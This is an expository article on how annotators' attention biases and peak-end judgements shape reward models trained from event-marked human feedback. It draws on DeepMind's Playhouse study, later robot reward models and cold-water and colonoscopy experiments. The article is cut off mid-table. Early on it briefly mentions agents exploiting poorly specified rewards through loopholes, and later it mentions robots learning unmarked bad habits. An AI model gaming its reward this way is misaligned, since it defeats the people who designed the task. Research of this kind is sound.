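# Salience biases in event-based human feedback and what reward models inherit from them

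## Marked moments, reward models and credit assignment

Event-based feedback trains an artificial agent, such as a household robot or a character in a simulated house, on human judgements. A person watches the agent's behaviour, marks the moments that look like successes or mistakes, and leaves the rest blank. A neural network learns from those marks to score behaviour, and its scores then train the agent. The agent therefore learns from what people noticed, and they notice some things far more readily than others.

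Suppose someone tells a household robot to put a cup on the shelf. The robot opens a cupboard, takes out a cup and walks off, leaving the cupboard door open. Halfway across the room it drops the cup. It then picks the cup up, puts it on the shelf and stops. Later a person watches the recording and clicks on four moments. They mark the drop as negative, and mark taking out the cup, picking it up again and putting it on the shelf as positive. They don't mark the robot opening the cupboard or leaving it open.

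The whole recording is an *episode*, one continuous stretch of an agent's behaviour, which many papers call a trajectory. Each click is an *event mark*, a positive or negative label on one moment, and any stretch without a mark is *silence*. The person who clicked is an *annotator* because they gave feedback after the robot had finished. Someone who gives feedback while the agent acts and learns is a *trainer*.

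### From rewards to reward models

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over the whole episode. Most algorithms discount later reward, so it counts for less. The reward is the agent's only information about what its designers want. This is easy to specify in chess, where a designer can give one point for a win. Tidying a kitchen is harder to specify, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how an agent with a poorly specified reward tends to find a loophole that earns high reward without doing the job.

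The alternative is to learn the reward from people. A *reward model* is a network that researchers train on human feedback to score behaviour, and whose scores then stand in for the missing reward. The prevalent way of fitting one goes back to a formula that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Show a person two options, A and B, to which the reward model gives the scores U(A) and U(B). The *Bradley-Terry model* makes the probability of each choice depend on the difference between the scores:

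P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(B) − U(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose the reward model gives 2.5 to the cup episode and 0.5 to another recording, in which the robot drops the cup and leaves it on the floor. The gap is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and 1/1.135 is about 0.88, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first recording 88% of the time. Scores of 102.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the gap.

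Training adjusts the network until such predictions fit the choices people made. Each adjustment is proportional to the probability the network gave to the recording the person rejected, so the gap widens a little (in proportion to 12%) if the person preferred the first recording, and narrows much more (in proportion to 88%) if they preferred the one with the cup on the floor. Because the formula uses probabilities, the network can still fit the choices of a person who occasionally picks the worse recording, though those choices shift the scores.

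Event marks fit the same formula once the two options are two moments of a single episode. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built DeepMind's marking system this way: a positive mark between an earlier and a later moment counts as a preference for the later one, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one. The score is then a *utility* U for the episode so far, from its first frame up to the given time, and the reward for a step is the change in U over that step. With invented numbers, the cup episode might come out like this:

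| Time | What the robot does | Mark | U afterwards | Reward since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Hears the instruction | none | 0 | |
| 0:20 | Takes the cup out of the cupboard | positive | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| 0:30 | Walks off, leaving the door open | none | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0:50 | Drops the cup | negative | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 1:05 | Picks it up | positive | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| 1:40 | Sets it on the shelf | positive | 2.5 | +1.5 |

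The rewards add up to 2.5, the last score minus the first, and the open door doesn't affect the sum. If nobody marked the door being closed either, a robot that closed it would also finish on 2.5. But it would get there a few seconds later, which would lower its discounted return, so the robot would have a slight reason to leave the door open.

### Whose credit assignment?

*Credit assignment* means deciding which earlier actions a piece of feedback is about. In event-based feedback, both the learning algorithm and the person giving feedback have to do this, but their tasks are different, and confusing them causes problems.

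The algorithm receives the +1.5 reward as the cup touches the shelf, but the grip, the route around the table and the opening of the cupboard all came earlier, and only some of them affected the outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described the difficulty of spreading the credit for a success over the many decisions behind it. The survey defines credit assignment as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Algorithms estimate this influence statistically. If the cup reaches the shelf more often after a firm grip than after a loose one, the firm grip gains value over many episodes.

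Before any of this, the person's mark is itself ambiguous. The annotator's negative click sits at one instant of the recording, but it may refer to the fingers opening, to the fast turn two seconds earlier that set the cup sliding, or just to the sight of a cup on the floor. The click does not record which. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), which also uses a household robot as its running example, calls the matching of feedback to actions "a challenge in itself". Reaction time adds to the problem for a trainer, because the robot has moved on by the time they press the button. An annotator can pause and rewind, which helps with the timing but does not resolve the ambiguity.

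In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) explain that an agent learning from rewards in its environment has to spread credit over its entire history. In their framework, TAMER, a trainer watches live, considers the long-term effects of what the agent has just done, and responds within a short window, so the algorithm only has to assign credit among the last few moments. This makes credit assignment easier, but Knox and Stone say it depends on an attentive trainer. It also depends on the trainer's foresight, because a trainer who does not think of the open door as a hazard gives the agent no feedback from which to learn about it.

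Later training also doesn't correct human marking mistakes. If someone marks the wrong moment, the reward model learns to reward that moment, and a better learning algorithm only traces the misplaced reward back to its causes more efficiently.

### Other ways of asking

The most common form of human feedback is the comparison, in which a person watches two recordings and picks the better one. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people generally find this easier than scoring recordings out of ten, because they can judge each recording against the other, although a single answer provides little information. Comparisons also suit short clips. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) report in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that a much-cited 2017 experiment used clips of one or two seconds. They also point out that watching two recordings before each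 choice takes time and effort.

A designer can instead ask for one verdict on a whole episode. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of reward models for agents that operate computers, three people judged each recorded task independently and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The labelling, including rechecks, took roughly 800 hours of human work. Such a verdict omits what happened during the episode. The cup episode counts as a success despite the drop. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), who train robots from event annotations in *Event2Reward*, illustrate the problem with another cup, which slips from the gripper on its way to a shelf. It is hard to quantify the progress that remains after the fall, yet the robot is plainly worse off than it was just before. An overall label does not show when progress was lost, or even whether any was. Ratings of whole episodes may also be subject to the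 peak-end rule, the finding that overall ratings of an experience track its most intense and its final moments.

At the other extreme, people can label every step. These labels are easy to learn from because each one is already attached to an action, which removes most of the credit assignment problem. But they take much more work to collect. At ten steps per second, the 100-second cup episode would need 1,000 labels, whereas the annotator clicked four times.

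Event marks fall between these forms, and their advantage is in long episodes that nobody can repeat. Abramson and colleagues liken comparing two free-form interactions to comparing apples and oranges, since each has its own room, conversation and tasks. Researchers could start both from the same position and ask the human partner to repeat the conversation, but long interactions diverge anyway, and a real kitchen cannot be reset. A mark requires only one recording, because the annotator compares the episode with itself a moment earlier.

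Robotics has the same need. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a single run on a real robot often mixes competent work, detours into failure, repeated attempts and useful recoveries. Training on the whole run may teach the robot to imitate the avoidable failures, but discarding the run loses the recoveries. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) work with assembly tasks of three to five minutes, such as building a model airplane. If the robot drops a screw, they want it to lose its progress on inserting that screw but keep its credit for the wing already in place. Their annotators mark where each subtask ends and which intervals went badly, without giving numerical scores, and a fixed rule turns those marks into a progress curve.

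Event marks save annotators effort only because annotators choose which moments to judge. When they give comparisons or step labels, they have to judge whatever the designer shows them.

### Where bias gets in

Bias can enter at three points: when people notice some moments and miss others, when they judge a moment and place it in time, and when the training loss assigns a value to moments nobody marked.

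*Salience* is how readily a moment draws an observer's attention, regardless of its importance. The *noticing rate* for a kind of event is the probability that annotators mark such an event when it occurs. A falling cup is sudden and probably loud, while a door left open is an omission that happens at no particular instant and may well be at the edge of the picture. Suppose annotators mark 90% of drops and 5% of open doors. If the two mistakes are equally common, the data will contain eighteen marks about drops for every mark about doors, even in a household that minds the doors more. Psychologists have long studied what observers miss, mostly in people who were not annotating agents. Their results can be used to predict which marks will be missing, but only measurements on annotators and reward models can show that the prediction holds.

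An annotator who notices a moment must still judge whether it is good or bad and mark when it happened. Picking the cup up off the floor could count as progress or only as repairing a mistake, and the annotator here gave it the same positive mark as taking it out of the cupboard. A positive or negative click doesn't record how good or bad an event was, so a chipped mug and a smashed heirloom get the same mark. Bad timing can do as much damage as bad judgement. If the negative click comes two seconds late, when the robot is already bending down to recover the cup, it penalizes the recovery instead of the mistake.

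The last point concerns the design of the *training loss* rather than human error. The training loss measures how badly a model fits its data, and training reduces it. Designers have to decide how the loss treats blank stretches, and they have made different choices. Knox and Stone make no update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have left, satisfied with the result. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 method that treats silence as a reward of zero, halfway between +0.5 for approval and −0.5 for disapproval. DeepMind's loss includes a term that pulls together the utilities at the two ends of an unmarked stretch. In the protocol of Cao and colleagues, an interval without a quality mark is "nominal", meaning that the robot is carrying out the task normally.

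If the loss skips the ten seconds in which the robot walks away from the open cupboard, the reward model has to generalise to them from moments that were marked. Assigning them a zero, or pulling the model towards equal utilities, teaches it that leaving the door open makes no difference. The nominal reading is reasonable where annotators have checked the whole recording for faults, since a missing mark then means that they found none. It goes wrong when they overlook a fault such as the open door, because the robot then receives full credit for normal progress as it walks away.

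## A trained system: DeepMind's Playhouse agents

In 2022, DeepMind ran a large trial of event marking in a simulated home called the Playhouse. The team took agents that could already follow simple instructions and trained them further on more than five million event marks, and published the study as *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The study is now four years old, and its main agent, with 71 million parameters, was very small by current standards. But the paper documents the whole process from the annotators' clicks to the agents' behaviour, including what the team told the annotators and how the loss handled the stretches they left unmarked.

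The Playhouse has several rooms full of toys, furniture and household objects, arranged differently each time. One player, the *setter*, types instructions or questions, and another, the *solver*, carries them out or answers them. The team first recorded people in both roles and trained an agent to copy the human solvers' actions (behavioural cloning). According to DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), agents without this training "just move randomly and speak nonsense", which leaves people little to judge.

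People then interacted with the agent in five-minute sessions, with the person as setter and the agent as solver. In some sessions, a second person watched the agent and was told to take over "upon a prominent agent failure", finish the task and hand control back. These recordings show mistakes next to their corrections, which is useful for training a reward model. But a failure was corrected only if the second person noticed it, so the data was filtered at an early stage.

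### What annotators marked

Annotators watched recordings from the solver's first-person view, moving the mouse left or right to run the video backwards or forwards and clicking to mark moments. They were told to mark a moment as positive if the solver completed an instruction or moved closer to completing one, and as negative if it made "a clear mistake" or did something irrelevant to the instruction.

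The team's worked example was an instruction to put an orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom. Picking up the duck, moving into the bedroom and placing it on the shelf all earned positive marks. The negative examples, which included some side effects, were picking up some other object, wandering into a different room, putting the duck down in the wrong place, saying random words and knocking over other things in the room.

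Annotators followed a stricter rule for speech. They had to mark every utterance by the solver as positive if it was correct and relevant, and negative otherwise. An unmarked utterance is therefore an oversight that anyone can find by searching the data. For movement, annotators chose which moments to mark, so a missing mark could mean several things.

The team summarised their request to annotators using the phrases "conspicuous progress" towards the current goal and "conspicuous errors or mistakes". The word "conspicuous" makes salience part of the request, so an annotator who passed over an inconspicuous error was arguably doing the job as described.

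Annotators probably also left out some marks because of how they viewed the recordings. In the cup example, an annotator who sees only the robot's view can't see the open door once the robot turns away from the cupboard. An annotator who skims a recording with the mouse also misses some of its frames. The team did not measure how many marks either problem prevented.

They collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, or about 14 per episode, one every 21 seconds. The annotated episodes come to roughly three and a half years of footage. Setters in the later live tests gave 3.5 instructions per episode, so if the annotated episodes ran at a similar pace, each instruction received about four marks, enough to cover a pick-up, a journey, a placement and perhaps one mistake.

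Episodes had 1.2 annotators on average, so at least four-fifths had only one. The study shows an example episode that six people marked, but it doesn't report how often two annotators marked the same event. That figure would have given a rough idea of the noticing rate, at least for events that one of them caught.

### How the loss reads marks and blanks

To train the reward model, the algorithm goes through every pair of times in an episode, an earlier t1 and a later t2, with utilities u1 and u2. How it treats each pair depends on the marks between t1 and t2. In the table, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry formula for a score gap of z.

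| Marks between t1 and t2 | Loss | Example from the cup episode |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | −log σ(u2 − u1) | 0:10 and 0:25: the robot takes out the cup |
| Negative only | −log σ(u1 − u2) | 0:40 and 1:00: it drops the cup |
| None | C(u2 − u1)² | 0:25 and 0:45: it walks off, leaving the door open |
| Both signs | none, pair ignored | 0:40 and 1:10: it drops the cup and picks it up |

In the first two rows, a click affects every pair of times that straddles it, unless a mark of the opposite sign also falls between them. This makes the method fairly tolerant of bad timing. If a click comes two seconds late, it mislabels only pairs with one end inside the two-second gap.

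The squared term in the third row is smallest when the two utilities are equal, so the loss treats an unmarked stretch as one in which nothing changed. That is sometimes right, but an annotator may also leave a stretch blank because the change was too slight to stand out, because it happened out of view, or because they skimmed past it. The loss does not distinguish these cases from no change. The term's strength depends on the weight C, for which the paper gives no value. The term appears only in the appendix, not in the main text's formula. A later section calculates the term's effect on the scores.

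The rule in the last row discards pairs that contain both a success and a mistake, because the marks don't show whether a drop followed by a recovery leaves the robot better or worse off than before.

The trained model then gives the agent a reward of r_t = U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t) at each step, where x_t is everything the solver has seen and heard up to time t. The team used a discount factor of 0.96 per step, so a reward loses half its weight with every 17 steps of delay.

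### Mistakes nobody had to notice

The team generated some negative examples artificially, so they did not rely on annotators to spot every error. For each episode, with a probability of 0.33, they either swapped the setter's instruction for one from another episode or replaced the solver's words with an utterance from elsewhere. For example, a recording of the robot putting a cup on a shelf becomes an example of failure if the instruction is changed to "bring me the book". The team says the swap "almost always" makes the behaviour wrong, though a random instruction occasionally fits.

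Swapping the instruction avoids the noticing problem for only one kind of error, because the movements stay the same. The model learns that fetching a cup is the wrong response to a request for a book, but learns nothing new about dropped cups or open cupboards. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) find the same limit across robotics in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods. Each way of constructing failures teaches a model to make a particular distinction. Counterfactual instructions, for example, teach it to tell tasks apart, but not to detect when a robot follows the right instruction badly, such as by putting the right object in the wrong place.

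### Results

For reinforcement learning, the team recreated the starting arrangement of a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's side of it while the agent acted freely. The replayed setter couldn't react, so the agent got no practice at real conversation. The agent also kept learning to imitate people throughout this stage. This makes it harder to infer the reward model's faults from the agent's behaviour, because the agent could still learn good habits that nobody marked by imitating people.

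In the main evaluation, live users acting as setters played with the agent for five minutes and then reported whether the interaction had succeeded. The agent trained on marks succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the agent trained by imitation alone, and it finished tasks faster. The paper gives this as 93% of the human rate in some places and 92% in others, and DeepMind's announcement uses 92%. These figures imply that human solvers succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time, respectively.

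The team also ran six scripted tasks, in which code generates an instruction and checks the outcome. The tasks were going to a place, lifting an object, positioning one object next to another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something exists. None of these checks supplied rewards during training. On all six tasks, the agent trained on marks beat both the imitation agent and another imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters. On "Position", imitation stopped helping after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate.

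A third test used 162 scenarios from episodes in which setters had tried to challenge the agent. Each agent continued every scenario ten times, and people judged the recordings. The team had introduced this format in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) as a faster substitute for live testing that still agreed well with live judgements. The agent trained on marks again did best. Agents trained directly on the scripted tasks' rewards did well on those tasks but poorly here, which suggests the scripted tasks are narrow.

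Finally, the team repeated the cycle on one task, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, annotated them, trained a reward model and a new agent, then did it again with 66,000 more. The success rate rose from 28% to 57% and then 72%, compared with 61% for human players.

The scripted tasks are the most useful of these results for judging whether annotators' marks are reliable, because code scored the tasks without any annotator's input. The code found more objects in the right place, which would be unlikely if the marks had recorded only what looks impressive on video. So the marks do carry information about getting tasks done. But the six tasks test only whether the agent did what the instruction asked. None of them counts objects knocked over or doors left open on the way, although a simulator that tracks its objects could easily have done so.

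The human ratings are weaker evidence on this point. A setter who is busy thinking up instructions and watching for their completion may well overlook the same things that annotators overlook, and a single yes or no at the end can't record details. An agent could reach an 89% success rate whether or not it left cupboards open along the way. The raters who judged the recorded scenarios and the towers could share these blind spots.

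The gains were much larger for movement, where annotators chose what to mark, than for speech, where they marked everything. This difference does not show that selective marking is harmless, because speech had other disadvantages. The team gave speech a smaller weight than movement in reinforcement learning, and the replayed setters could not hold a conversation.

The team also tried a more direct reward model, which predicted the marks themselves. At each time step it estimated the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark, sampled one of the three outcomes from those probabilities, and gave the agent a reward of +1, −1 or 0 accordingly. Agents trained this way did better than those trained by imitation but much worse than those trained on utilities. The paper doesn't explain why. Timing is a plausible reason, since predicting marks requires getting the exact moment right,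 which the pairwise loss doesn't require. The direct model would also have reproduced the annotators' noticing rate in the reward. If annotators mark a fault one time in twenty, the agent is penalized for it about one time in twenty.

### The team's warning about short-sighted agents

Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that people may concentrate on "local-in-time" judgements because these are easier to make, and that the loss weights every mark equally. If annotators misjudge the intermediate steps, the reward model can fail to capture long-term consequences and produce what the team calls myopic agents. Such an agent may avoid an action that annotators have often marked as a mistake, even when it is the only route to the goal.

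The annotation instructions show how this could happen. Suppose the orange duck is under a blanket. The solver has to lift the blanket first, but the instructions list picking up "an object that isn't an orange duck" as a negative event. A thoughtful annotator would mark lifting the blanket as positive because it brings the solver closer to the duck, but a hurried one would follow the list and mark it as negative.

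As a remedy, DeepMind's researchers suggest collecting judgements over longer interactions, which would give the agent fewer rewards to learn from. They also note that a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have already judged, so annotation has to continue as the agent changes. New rounds give annotators another chance to catch an old fault, but once the agent has stopped making conspicuous mistakes, most of those that remain may be inconspicuous.

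### Later systems

DeepMind's later work in the Playhouse asked people simpler questions. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, used recordings in which raters had noted only whether the solver completed the task and, if so, at which frame. Where raters disagreed, the majority decided, and the median frame became the moment of success. They trained a model on 546,887 such recordings to answer questions like whether the agent had placed the cactus left of the sofa. A missing mark is now unambiguous, since a recording without a success frame is a failure. However, the labels don't record mistakes made along the way, such as dropping a cup on the way to the shelf.

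In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) still trained its agent in the Playhouse, as well as in commercial video games. The agent's main rewards came from programs that check whether a task is complete. People gave yes-or-no success ratings and side-by-side comparisons, and a Gemini model did the scoring in experiments on self-improvement. The team does not describe using free event marks.

Event marks came back in robotics in 2026 because the cheaper alternative has a fault. Many robot reward models learn from elapsed time, so a frame halfway through a successful demonstration counts as 50% progress. The progress score from such a model can keep rising while the robot fumbles. When Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots, the moment-by-moment scores tracked how far the execution had run more closely than the actual state of the task. None of the models signalled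 when the camera had missed the decisive view, so they have the same trouble as Playhouse annotators with things out of sight.

The new systems ask annotators for something more specific than conspicuous events. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu et al., 2026), annotators mark only the moment when a robot's operator starts to correct a mistake, because people can disagree about when the mistake began. Training then uses a pairwise loss much like DeepMind's to lower the score around the mark relative to the moments shortly before and after it. In *ARM* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026), annotators label intervals as progressive, regressive or stagnant. Nie and colleagues record stalls, losses of progress and recoveries, and link each one to an earlier state for comparison.

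None of the three uses DeepMind's rule that an unmarked stretch means no change:

| Study | What people label | What training does with an unmarked stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Abramson and colleagues | Conspicuous progress and errors | Pulls its two ends to equal utility |
| Qin and colleagues | The start of each correction | Scores it as steady progress, by elapsed time |
| Mao and colleagues | Each interval, including stagnant ones | Does not arise, since "no change" is a label |
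| Nie and colleagues | Stalls, losses and recoveries | Scores it by elapsed time if the episode succeeds without any event; otherwise gives it no progress label |

A missed mistake does more harm under Qin and colleagues' rule than under DeepMind's, because the model learns that the mistake was progress. Their marks also miss any fault that the human operator never corrects, such as a cupboard left open, because there is no correction to mark. The method works well for the faults it does cover. With 30 annotated recordings per task, the model scored 0.74 on a measure of whether it rates the moments before a mistake above the mistake itself, against 0.09 to 0.33 for three models trained without such marks. Robots trained with the model's help succeeded in 80% of trials across four tasks, compared with 63% for a progress-based model and 41% for plain imitation.

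Labelling every interval can be faster than locating the boundaries between subtasks. In a trial with five annotators, Mao and colleagues found that a person could label 250 samples in an eight-hour shift using the three categories, compared with 100 when they had to locate boundaries. On a towel-folding task, the new reward model raised the success rate from 78.5% to 92.3% with the same method of training the robot, and a better training method raised it to 99.4%. The network changed along with the labels, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the labels alone.

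Nie and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether event labels add anything. They trained one reward model on elapsed-time labels alone, a second on those labels plus preferences between whole episodes, and a third on those labels plus comparisons from events within an episode. They then used each model to train simulated robots on four tasks. The success rate, averaged over the course of training, was 19.6% with elapsed time alone, 19.4% with preferences added and 36.7% with event comparisons added. A control trained on the same mix of recordings with the event loss switched off reached 19.1%, so the gain came from the comparisons, not the extra footage. Event comparisons were not enough on their own, however. A model that continued training on them alone gave almost the same score to every frame, with an average range of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

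Their quality checks also indicate how often annotators get events wrong, which the Playhouse study does not. A language model and a person labelled each recording independently. On 8,146 recordings from one source, they chose the same main category 87.56% of the time. A third person reviewed 1,370 recordings with conflicting or incomplete labels and sided with the human annotator in 1,079 cases and with the model in 230. Auditors checked 800 of the recordings where the two had agreed and found 26 that needed correcting. These error rates are low, but the annotators had a short list of events to look for in every recording, all concerning progress on the task. An open cupboard door would not have been on the list unless the instruction mentioned the door.

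## Experiments on judging whole episodes: peak, end and duration

Many feedback schemes ask people for one verdict on a whole episode, as DeepMind did in its live tests of the Playhouse agents. People must combine the episode's good and bad moments into a single judgement. Psychologists have studied how people do this since the early 1990s, mostly with pain and discomfort, because volunteers can easily report how bad the experience is at each moment and how bad it was overall.

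The simplest way to combine the moments of an episode is to add them up. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) defends adding with an example about painful daily injections. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth accepts that overall suffering is a sum. If so, extra pain at the end can only make an experience worse.

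People's ratings often break that rule. They tend to follow the peak-end rule instead:

peak-end score = (most intense moment + final moment) / 2

This formula leaves out duration, so people who follow it also show duration neglect, which means their overall ratings depend little on how long the experience lasted.

Duration neglect is clearly a mistake when judging pain, but whether it is a mistake when judging an agent depends on the behaviour. If a robot leaves a tap running, it wastes water every second, so three minutes is worse than one. But a robot doesn't do twice as much good by taking twice as long to carry a cup to the shelf.

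### The cold-water experiment

The best-known demonstration comes from *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993). Thirty-two male students at the University of California each held a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand spent 60 seconds at 14 °C, then another 30 seconds while hidden pumps warmed the water to about 15 °C, which most students found less painful but still painful. Nobody told the students that the trials would differ, and the order varied from one student to the next. During each trial, they used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. Afterwards, they chose which trial to repeat.

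Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one plus half a minute more. Their choices depended on how much relief they had felt. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last half minute, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who had felt little or no relief, 6 chose the short trial and 5 the long one. The peak-end rule predicts a near-even split among these 11, because their worst and final moments were about equally bad in both trials.

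The students also misremembered the long trial in ways that fit their choice, rating it on average as less uncomfortable overall and easier to cope with than the short one. One student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense," after comparing the lengths of the trials.

The dial might have produced the result by drawing attention to the worst and last moments, so Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without it. This time, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. That is weak evidence, since a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten if people chose at random. The two groups together give stronger evidence, with 46 of 69 people choosing the long trial.

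These choices are hard to reconcile with the idea that people add up discomfort over time. They are weaker evidence for the peak-end rule, because half a minute of warmer water may lower a trial's average discomfort as well as improve its ending. The students were also judging their own pain from memory, whereas an annotator judges someone else's behaviour and can usually replay it.

### Judging someone else's experience

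Varey and Kahneman (1992) put participants in a position closer to the annotator's. Participants read lists of discomfort ratings, supposedly made every five minutes by people sitting through something unpleasant, such as loud drilling noise. The ratings ran from 0 (no discomfort) to 10 (almost unbearable). For each list, participants judged how bad the whole experience had been.

According to Kahneman and colleagues, a simple combination of the peak and final ratings accounted for 94% of the variance in these judgements. Duration accounted for only another 3%, although the main set of experiences ranged from 15 to 35 minutes. Participants judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though it added five minutes of discomfort. They could see all the numbers on the page, so forgetting can't explain this.

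Doctors and nurses showed the same pattern when they rated real patients' discomfort. In an early study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, patients reported their pain every minute and then rated the whole procedure. The attending doctor and nurse separately rated each patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's reports. Kahneman and colleagues report that the worst and final moments dominated the observers' ratings too, and that those ratings were unrelated to the length of the procedure, which varied from 4 to 69 minutes.

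Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, report the patients' own memories of pain, from 154 people undergoing colonoscopy and 133 having kidney stones broken up with shock waves. The total pain they remembered correlated with peak pain and with pain in the last three minutes, and they didn't remember long procedures as worse than short ones. Critics have objected that anaesthetic was affecting most of the colonoscopy patients. That objection doesn't apply to the doctors and nurses, but they could only infer pain from outward signs. A patient who cries out is easier to read than one in steady discomfort, so some of the weight the staff gave to the worst moment may reflect what they could see.

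Tests of television picture quality are much more like annotation, because people watch a recording and score it. Hands and Avons (2001), in *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality*, ran five experiments with 30-second digital video sequences that were distorted for part of their length. Viewers scored a sequence lower if the worst stretch came at the end than if it came at the beginning. How long the distortion lasted made little difference, and its peak intensity predicted the scores best. Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, modelled overall ratings of a three-minute video from viewers' moment-by-moment ratings. In their model, each moment's weight decays exponentially with its distance from the end, so later moments count for more, but earlier ones still count.

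If people who annotate robot behavior judge in the same way, they should penalize a brief, violent wobble more than a long, mild one, and a mistake in the last few seconds more than one in the first few. But picture quality is a single property that viewers can see at every instant, while judging an agent also requires knowing what it was supposed to do.

In *Evaluating Dynamic Performance* (Reb and Cropanzano, 2007), participants rated employees using weekly performance information from a simulated 26-week period. Average performance strongly affected the ratings, but so did the trend, with improving employees rated above declining ones. By analogy, a robot that starts clumsily and finishes neatly might receive a higher score than one that does the same things in the opposite order. That could be reasonable if the annotator cares about the final result, but the score would be a poor measure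 of how much the robot spilled along the way.

Later performances can also change how raters judge an earlier one. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance*, 183 people watched videotapes of an average lecture followed by either two good lectures or two poor ones. Among people who gave their ratings after a delay, those who had seen the good lectures rated the average one more favourably than those who had seen the poor ones. Annotators who watch a batch of recordings and score them all at the end might make the same error. Scoring each recording straight after watching it would be an easy precaution.

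### Peak-end or plain average?

The combined evidence for the peak-end rule is strong, but it does not rule out the possibility that people average all the moments instead. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes in a meta-analysis. Peak-end scores correlated with people's overall ratings at r = 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), while duration had essentially no effect. The peak-end score predicted overall ratings better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend or the variability did. It did not clearly outperform the plain average of all the moments, which had a comparable effect.

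A correlation of 0.581 corresponds to about a third of the variation in ratings, far below the 94% from the 1992 experiment. The 1992 figure was probably calculated from ratings averaged over many participants, which smooths out individual differences.

The comparison with the average matters because annotators who follow the peak-end rule ignore most of the episode, while those who average take every moment into account, even if they ignore length. A designer should therefore worry much more about annotators who follow the peak-end rule.

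Researchers often cannot tell the two apart, as the 1992 example shows. In this table higher numbers mean more discomfort, and the last row is a variant with a less comfortable ending:

| Discomfort ratings | Sum | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2, 5, 8, 6 | 21 | 5.25 | 7 |

Adding 4 to the end of the series improves both the average and the peak-end score, so a preference for the longer series fits either rule. Adding 6 instead makes the average slightly worse but still improves the peak-end score, so a preference for the longer series would fit only the peak-end rule.

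Liersch and McKenzie, who devised that variant, repeated the 1992 task with students in San Diego and analysed each person's answers separately (*Duration neglect by numbers*, 2009). Across the whole group, the mean ratings correlated almost equally with the average (0.87) and the peak-end score (0.84). Among the 37 students who saw plain lists of numbers, however, averaging best described the answers of 59%, the peak-end rule 19%, and adding up the numbers 5%. None of the three rules fitted the rest. A small minority had made the whole group look as if it was following the peak-end rule. They add that Fredrickson and Kahneman's own person-by-person analysis of ratings of unpleasant films did not favour the peak-end rule either.

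But they found the opposite in a second group of 38 students, who saw the same numbers in a list with ten outlined slots, some of them empty. The peak-end rule best described 58% of this group, and averaging only 29%. Liersch and McKenzie think this was probably random variation, though they allow that the layout may have drawn attention to peaks and ends. With fewer than 40 people each, the groups are too small to give a firm estimate of how many annotators judge in either way.

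Cojuharenco and Ryvkin (2008) explain why an experience's peak-end score and its average are so closely related. People differ in how strongly they react, so someone who finds everything unpleasant will report both high average and high peak unpleasantness. If each moment also resembles the one before it, the peak and the end resemble the moments around them, and those two moments can represent many. Cojuharenco and Ryvkin show that these conditions make the two scores rank experiences similarly, and that the association between the scores is high in real data. Where it is high, a peak-end judge will usually pick the episode that is better on average.

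Steady behaviour therefore gives the peak-end rule little opportunity to do harm. The trouble comes with episodes whose best or last moments are unlike the rest. Suppose an annotator watches two five-minute recordings of a robot and privately scores each minute out of ten:

| | Minute 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
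| Episode B | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 5.8 | 8.5 |

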